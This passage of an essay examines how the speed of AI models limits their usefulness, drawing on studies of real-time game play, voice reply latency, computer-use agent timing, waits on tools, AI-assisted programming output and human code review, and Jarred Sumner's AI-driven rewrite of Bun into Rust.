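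Overlapping the two removes the pauses but not the delay in responding to surprises. If a cup starts to slip just after this robot looks at it, the robot doesn't look again for a second and then needs 200 milliseconds to plan, so it takes 1.2 seconds to respond. Looking more often would shorten this delay, but not below the 200 milliseconds that planning takes.

### Learning when to stop thinking

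AgileThinker gives the fast model a fixed share of each step, although some moves need far more thought than others. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single model to decide how long to think. They used a small open model with 4 billion parameters and the games Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road.

They made three changes to ordinary training. First, the game kept moving while the model reasoned, so thinking too long could get the frog run over. Second, each new state of the game was added to the model's reasoning as soon as it appeared, so the model could revise its plan while still reasoning. Third, the games sped up over the course of training. The first stage allowed 1,600 tokens between game updates, and each later stage cut that by about a fifth, down to as few as 50.

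On a Frogger task that none of the models had trained on, the results were:

| Method | Games won at 400 tokens per update | Games won at 50 tokens per update | Main cause of losses at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the game paused | 49.2% | 0% | the model acted too late |
| Training with reasoning cut off at the limit | 97.2% | 24.2% | the model chose badly |
| Live training with all three changes | 94.6% | 69.3% | mostly acting too late |

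The model that had trained with the game paused never made a reasoning error in this test. At the highest speed, it lost every game because a car hit the frog while the model was still thinking. The cut-off method always answered in time, but its answers were often wrong. With plenty of time, the cut-off method did slightly better than the full method, so learning to manage time has little value in that case.

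In Snake, most of the improvement at the highest speed came from training with a live clock, which raised the average reward on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55 out of 1. The full method, which adds other techniques, reached 0.85. On an unfamiliar task, the full method reached 0.60 and live training alone reached 0.52, so part of the gain from the extra techniques was specific to the familiar tasks.

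This suggests that some of the poor performance on RealtimeBench comes from a lack of practice and is not an unavoidable drawback of being capable. But the evidence comes from one small model on tiny boards, and the researchers could slow the game down during training, which they could not do with the physical world.

### When the slower model wins

In some games a better decision is worth a longer wait. Park and colleagues had three language models play StarCraft II against the game's built-in opponent, first with the game paused while the models decided and then live. GPT-4o-mini took 19.6 seconds per step, GPT-4o took 27.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 99.2. At the easy level, all three won every match when the game was paused, but only GPT-4o won any live matches, and it won all of them. GPT-4o-mini presumably lost because its decisions were not good enough to make up for a 20-second delay.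 Gemini 2.5 Pro lost although it had matched GPT-4o when the game was paused. At the hard level, all three lost every live match.

*OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game while the model computes, then advances it by the time the model took. GPT-5.5 had by far the longest delay, about 16 seconds against 4 to 7 for the other models, but it still had the highest average win rate in a two-player game, 0.60. GPT-5.4 had the lowest, 0.07. The delays left each player with only about 18 actions a game, and many games ended in draws, so careful choices may have mattered more than usual.

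Fighting games give the opposite result. In Street Fighter, *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) found that agents with response times only 20% shorter consistently beat slower ones. The game has limited strategic depth, and small models with good instructions can choose effective moves. The result was similar in the shooting game Doom. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), a specialised model with 1.3 million parameters answered in 29 milliseconds and killed ten enemies. The best of four language models, Gemini Flash Lite, took 1.1 seconds and killed five. A model with 120 billion parameters took 26.7 seconds and killed none. Each decision covered 571 milliseconds of play to give the slower models more of a chance, but those models played only three to ten games each.

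Whether a model responds fast enough depends on both how long it takes to decide and how long the decision stays useful. An extra second of thought is worth more in StarCraft, where a decision to build an army still makes sense minutes later, than in Street Fighter, where a decision to block is useless once the punch has landed.

### Spoken replies

In conversation, people typically start to answer a question about 200 milliseconds after it ends, roughly the time of a simple reaction. Preparing to say even one word takes about 600 milliseconds, so people predict how the question will end and compose a reply while the other person is still talking.

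Early voice assistants waited for silence, turned the speech into text, wrote an answer and read it out. OpenAI said in May 2024 that this process had taken an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, and that GPT-4o, which handled sound directly, answered in 320 milliseconds. The chat models that *Ultra Instinct* described in mid-2025 took about half a second. By these figures, a good voice model begins its reply between a tenth and a third of a second later than a person would. These measurements are old for this field, and the first set comes from OpenAI, which sells the models.

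Speech at 140 words per minute needs only about three tokens a second, a twentieth of the 61 that Opus 4.7 reportedly produces, so a model can easily keep up once it starts talking. The delay before the first word is the harder problem. A model that reasoned for 1,000 tokens at 61 a second would leave 16 seconds of silence. The software also has to detect whether the speaker has finished or is only pausing. If it waits for half a second of silence, its reply already comes later than a person's typically would, and if it waits for less, it will interrupt people who stop to think.

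Predicting the end of a sentence, as people do, would avoid most of that wait. Another option is to split the job again. In 2024, Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić proposed a design in which one model keeps the conversation going while a second reasons and plans in the background. This shortens the silence, though the reply still takes as long. People do something similar when they say "let me think" and then take several seconds to answer.

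### A hardware problem or a lasting trade-off

Faster chips could remove much of the handicap on RealtimeBench. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.51 live and about 44 with the games paused, which estimates how it would score if it answered instantly. It takes 19 seconds to respond, so it would have to run about 36 times as fast to match Jev's 0.52 seconds. A fast mode that gave the full 2.5-times speedup would cut its response time only to 7.6 seconds. But a Llama-70B model on Cerebras hardware produced 1,500 tokens a second, about 25 times the rate reported for Opus 4.7. The same speedup would cut GPT-6.1 Sol's response time to about 0.8 seconds, close to that of StartLux 27B, which had the best live score. This is optimistic, since a large frontier model is harder to run at such speeds and the time to the first token may not shrink as much.

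A faster chip lets a model generate more tokens per second, but a model that must answer within 50 tokens still has less room to reason than one that can use 400. Even the model that Schneider and colleagues trained to manage its time earned 18% less reward on familiar tasks with the 50-token limit than with the 400-token limit.

I expect faster hardware to make models quick enough for tasks with a fixed deadline. In a game of Snake where the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, a model has time for about 40 tokens per move at 61 tokens a second and 1,000 at 1,500 a second. In Frogger, 400 tokens were nearly enough. The gap between turns in human conversation is also a deadline that won't shrink. Once a model can do all the useful thinking in the time available, more speed doesn't help.

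In a contest, by contrast, the rival sets the deadline. If two companies run equally good models in Street Fighter and both buy chips ten times as fast, thinking longer than the rival still leads to better choices but lets the rival act first. Each company has to decide how much of the added speed to use for longer thinking. Developers face this choice even without a rival. Hamidou Dia of Google Cloud told Journal du Net that some of its teams get a time budget for a process, such as 10 seconds, and that a team that cuts the process to 5 seconds can use the other 5 elsewhere.

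*SwarmBrain* (2024) used GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4 to play StarCraft II because GPT-4, which understood the game better, took about twice as long to respond. Chips have become much faster since, but in October 2026 Pan and colleagues still found the strongest model they tested too slow to play. This is partly because developers have used the extra speed to run bigger models and longer reasoning. As long as extra reasoning keeps improving the answers, the best model available will probably not be the fastest.

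## How much faster whole computer tasks become

Most office work has no deadlines like those in Snake or Street Fighter, because a spreadsheet does not change while its user thinks. The relevant measure is how long the whole task takes. By Amdahl's law, the gain from direct access to data depends on the share of that time spent finding, moving and entering information. If that share is 85%, eliminating it makes the work 6.7 times as fast.

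### Licklider's record of his own hours

The 85% comes from the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He could find no time-and-motion study of scientific or technical work, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent his own working time. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours teaching an assistant to plot them, and then saw the answer at once. Another time, he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

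Licklider also admitted that he chose which problems to attempt more by the clerical effort involved than by their intellectual difficulty. An office worker who checks only five of 40 invoices because each record takes so long to open is making the same kind of choice. Records of working hours don't include the work that people skip for this reason.

Licklider's 85% figure is weak evidence about work today. He studied only himself, and he soon noticed that the main thing he did was keep records. Much of the 85% was calculating and plotting, which a spreadsheet now does in moments, so ordinary computer users already have much of the gain. The rest is in the time people spend looking for information, moving it between programs and telling the software what to do.

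### Adding up keystrokes

Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, offered a way to estimate that remaining time. The model treats a computer task as a sequence of small actions, each with a standard duration. As Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, explains, a designer lists the actions and adds up their times, and can do so before anyone has built the software. Syntagm's *Keystroke Level Model Calculator* gives these values:

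| Symbol | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| K | press a key or mouse button | 0.2 seconds |
| P | point at something with the mouse | 1.1 seconds |
| H | move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 seconds |
| M | prepare mentally | 1.35 seconds |
| R | wait for the computer | the designer measures it |

An M goes before every action the user does not fully anticipate. Someone who types 4250 prepares once for the whole number, not once for each digit.

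Suppose a person copies ten four-digit figures from a document into a form next to it on the screen. She clicks into each box with the mouse, types the figure, and clicks Submit after the last one.

| Step | Actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Take in the figure and where it goes | M | 1.35 |
| Point to the box and click | P + K | 1.30 |
| Move the hand to the keyboard | H | 0.40 |
| Type four digits | 4K | 0.80 |
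| Move the hand back to the mouse | H | 0.40 |
| **One figure** | | **4.25** |
| Ten figures | | 42.50 |
| Click Submit | M + P + K | 2.65 |
| **Whole task** | | **45.15** |

The eleven mental steps take 14.85 seconds. If everything else took no time, the task would be 3.0 times as fast. This speedup depends heavily on M, the time assumed for each mental step, which is an average over many kinds of task. If M were half as long, the speedup would be about 5.

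The speedup also depends on the form. If the Tab key moves from one box to the next, she can keep her hands on the keyboard, and the task takes 26.75 seconds. Removing everything except the mental steps then makes the task only 1.8 times as fast. Copying and pasting each figure takes 4.95 seconds, which is slower than typing it. Pasting is faster only for entries of eight characters or more.

These figures assume that every number passes through her mind. A program with access to both files could move the whole column after a single decision. That would take one mental step of 1.35 seconds instead of 45.15 seconds, a speedup of about 33. A person who can write a short script gets the same benefit, but if the script takes ten minutes to write, she breaks even only at the fourteenth form.

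The model describes an expert who makes no mistakes on a routine job. Real users mistype and check their entries, which adds both kinds of time. Card and Moran wrote in 1986 that the user's thinking, not the computer's interface, set the pace of text editing. But when Whiteside, Archer and colleagues (1982) recorded office staff doing their normal work, only about half of the keystrokes entered text. A quarter moved the cursor and an eighth deleted something. A program that can replace a paragraph in a file doesn't need to move the cursor.

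### Typing and understanding in programming

Copying figures is a favourable case for direct access because the person has nothing to work out. Programming is a less favourable case because typing is a small part of it. Xin Xia and colleagues recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers and reported in 2018 that the developers spent about 58% of their time understanding existing programs, 24% moving between files and windows, and 5% editing code.

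With these shares, a programmer who could write code instantly would finish only 1.05 times as fast. If moving around were instant too, the work would take 29% less time, making it 1.4 times as fast. The human-speed copy of the office worker gained about as much on an email. A language model would also shorten the 58%, because it can take in a long file in seconds, but that gain comes from faster thinking rather than better access.

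### Agents that click

Computer-use agents are language models that receive screenshots and respond with mouse and keyboard actions. OSWorld, a widely used test of such agents, consists of small jobs in ordinary desktop programs. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two leading agents on 39 of these jobs. Taking the screenshots and carrying out the actions used 1.1% of one agent's time and 3.3% of the other's. Nearly all the rest went on calls to large models, which planned each step and then judged the plan or its result.

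The interface therefore seems to add almost no time, but every click also requires a new picture and a new plan. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job for which Abhyankar and colleagues allow a beginner 30 seconds. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had to reprocess all the earlier steps each time. When the researchers compared 16 agents with sequences of steps that people had worked out by hand, even the best took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

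Agents have since become much faster. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting scored 90.8% on 50 OSWorld tasks, taking an average of 89.5 seconds per task. That is close to the couple of minutes that Abhyankar and colleagues thought a human expert might need, although neither group timed people on these 50 tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran an experiment close to a direct test of whether faster input and output makes an agent faster. They cut the delay between an agent's action and the next picture of the screen from the two or three seconds of a standard setup to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, and changed nothing else about the agent. Interface time per task fell from 12.68 seconds to 0.34. The average task should then have taken about 77 seconds, but it took 99.0, 11% longer than before.

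Screenshots now arrived before the programs had finished responding. In one run the agent opened a Save As window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and asked for another, which came 5.8 seconds later. Waiting a tenth of a second would have been enough. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that the models had never been trained at this speed. The argument for direct access depends on the agent waiting when that is better, which this one failed to do.

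Other changes did save time. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra took 127 seconds per task when it could send several actions at once and 183 when it had to send them one by one. Its score was the same either way. More reasoning sometimes saved time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds at its low reasoning setting and 268 at medium, because at the low setting it kept repeating actions that had failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

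### Clicking against direct access

Neither study ran the same tasks with direct access to the data, but their figures allow a rough estimate for the ten-figure form. Filling it in takes 21 actions: ten clicks, ten entries and Submit. The estimate assumes that the model needs 50 tokens to describe each action, writes 61 tokens a second and takes half a second to start. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra had 12.68 seconds of interface time for an average of 5.9 batches of actions, so each picture took about 2.15 seconds. A direct call to the form's database would take perhaps 100 tokens to send all ten figures.

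| Method | Time for the form |
|---|---|
| Person with mouse and keyboard | 45 seconds |
| Agent, one action per picture | 73 seconds |
| Agent, all 21 actions in one batch | 20 seconds |
| Agent, one direct call | 2 seconds |

On these assumptions, direct access is about 35 times as fast as clicking step by step and about ten times as fast as clicking in one batch. If the agent first produced a thousand tokens of hidden reasoning, the times in the last two rows would each rise by 16 seconds, and direct access would be only twice as fast as the batch.

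Direct access is also not always available. Many programs can be used only through their windows and buttons, which is the main reason for building agents that click. If the form belongs to another company's website, the agent may have to fill it in as a person would.

### Waiting for tools

An agent with direct access still has to think. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, examines eight customer-service conversations in which an agent looked things up and changed records by calling other programs. Reasoning made up 86% of the tokens the agent wrote, and the calls and replies to customers made up the other 14%. If this small sample is typical, instant calls and replies would save at most a seventh of the agent's writing time.

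The agent also has to wait for the programs it calls, which developers usually call tools. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, measured this wait for several kinds of agent on two computers, one with a faster graphics chip than the other. The model ran on the graphics chip, and the tools mostly ran on ordinary processors.

| Job | Share of time on tools, slower graphics chip | Share of time on tools, faster graphics chip |
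|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a 115-gigabyte collection of documents | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Working out the shapes of heavy molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Programming | 25–38% | up to 65% |
| Mathematics with an online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

Tools took a larger share of the time on the second computer mainly because the model finished sooner. In the programming job, their share reached 65%, at which point even an instant model would make the agent only 1.5 times as fast. In document search, their share was 89%, which limits the gain to 1.1 times. The models in these tests were small, with at most 32 billion parameters. With a large model that reasons at length, running the model would take a greater share of the time, so the share spent on tools is probably lower for the leading models.

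Faster processors do not remove the wait either. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) raised a processor's clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, but an agent's work on that processor became only 1.15 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, only about a quarter of that work sped up with the clock. With eight agents running at once, the work became 1.34 times as fast.

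### From written code to released software

Programming has become the main test of what happens when software takes over the writing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared the two at successive stages of the work. Developers save their changes in bundles called commits and propose them to a project as pull requests, which colleagues can check before accepting. A release is a version of the program for people to use.

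| Measure | Output after adopting all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since AI tools may write longer programs than people would, but the increases continue to shrink through every later row. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases.

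They express the effect as an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, no amount of extra code makes up for missing human effort. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to that end. If the code from the previous stage and human effort count equally, a stage's output is

Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of incoming code, H is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code with the same human effort raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by 26% and no more. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but with any weights the formula sets a ceiling.

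Released software is useful only if people use it. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a growing share never reached even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them, but the data do not distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

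Estimates for programmers as a whole are smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this raises online code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% average includes people who barely use AI, while the study by Demirer and colleagues covers people who adopted it.

### Human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied engineers at a single company, whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their pull requests within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened in early 2025.

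The AI tools probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same month, to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole company, and their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. This figure is uncertain too, because developers chose when to start using AI. The rise does not seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

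The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Because the pull requests were also longer, reading all of the code would have meant reading roughly 3.5 times as many lines. Instead, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable ones by the same author.

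The process becomes faster, with less human checking, and nobody knows yet what harm this does. Developers undid changes no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures would not capture defects, incidents or code that later becomes hard to maintain.

Not all other organisations have cut back on review in the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed a steady share, about 80%, of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted pull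 requests that a person wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Many of these projects may have had nobody else to ask.

Human review therefore limits output only as long as people require it. At the company in He and colleagues' paper, the number of pull requests kept rising because the company let many through without a human reading them.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

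Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, spent a year writing its first version in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. He had expected a small team to need a full year, about 33 times as long. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and this is his own account.

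Fast typing explains little of this. At six words a line, an average typist would need about 129 eight-hour days to type the original program. A team of four has about 920 working days in a year, so typing would take roughly a seventh of the team's year. At its peak, the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, as fast as 150 average typists. The log in Sumner's post shows nearly 800,000 lines added on the first of the 11 days, but none of the code worked at the end of the first pass. The remaining stages were spent fixing compiler errors, getting individual commands to run and working through the failing tests.

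Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once and had two more review each piece of code. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and he told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors in code that looked plausible and compiled, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, then most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process.

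A faster rewrite also leaves less time for extra work to accumulate. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a rewrite estimated to take nine months. After nine months, six months of work remain because colleagues have added features to the old version in the meantime. If every month of rewriting creates two-thirds of a month of extra work, the rewrite takes 27 months. A process 33 times as fast creates only a fiftieth as much work as it completes, so a rewrite that would take 11 days without the added features takes about 11.2.

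In July, Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, apparently on millions of devices. The project had not yet included it in a numbered release outside its test channel.

### Whether automatic tests explain the difference

Bun's tests included about a million checks. Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests ran on both the original Zig version and the Rust translation. This meant nobody had to read half a million lines of code to check that the translation behaved like the original.

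Suppose a code change takes 60 minutes to write and 30 minutes for a colleague to review. If AI cuts the writing to 6 minutes, the whole task takes 36 minutes instead of 90, which is 2.5 times as fast. If a five-minute run of automatic tests can also replace the review, the task takes 11 minutes, which is 8.2 times as fast as the original.

The tests probably explain much of the gap, but Bun also differed from most projects in other ways. Sumner was copying an existing program, so he hardly had to decide what it should do, and he could approve the result himself. Bun already had users, with more than 22 million downloads a month, and Sumner's employer makes the model. Automatic review alone cannot explain the gap, since AI reviewers covered 84% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company, where output per developer rose by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.

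A proper test of the explanation would give the same AI tools to projects with thorough tests and to projects with few, and compare how much each released. The closest evidence is that AI raised output by about 44% in the company's newer code and by 12% in its older code, though the 12% is statistically uncertain. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the code's age from that of the technology it used, and they did not measure how well tests covered the code.

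Most new software also has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone has to decide what it should do before anyone can write the tests. Automatic tests can check whether a new app works, but not whether anyone wants it.
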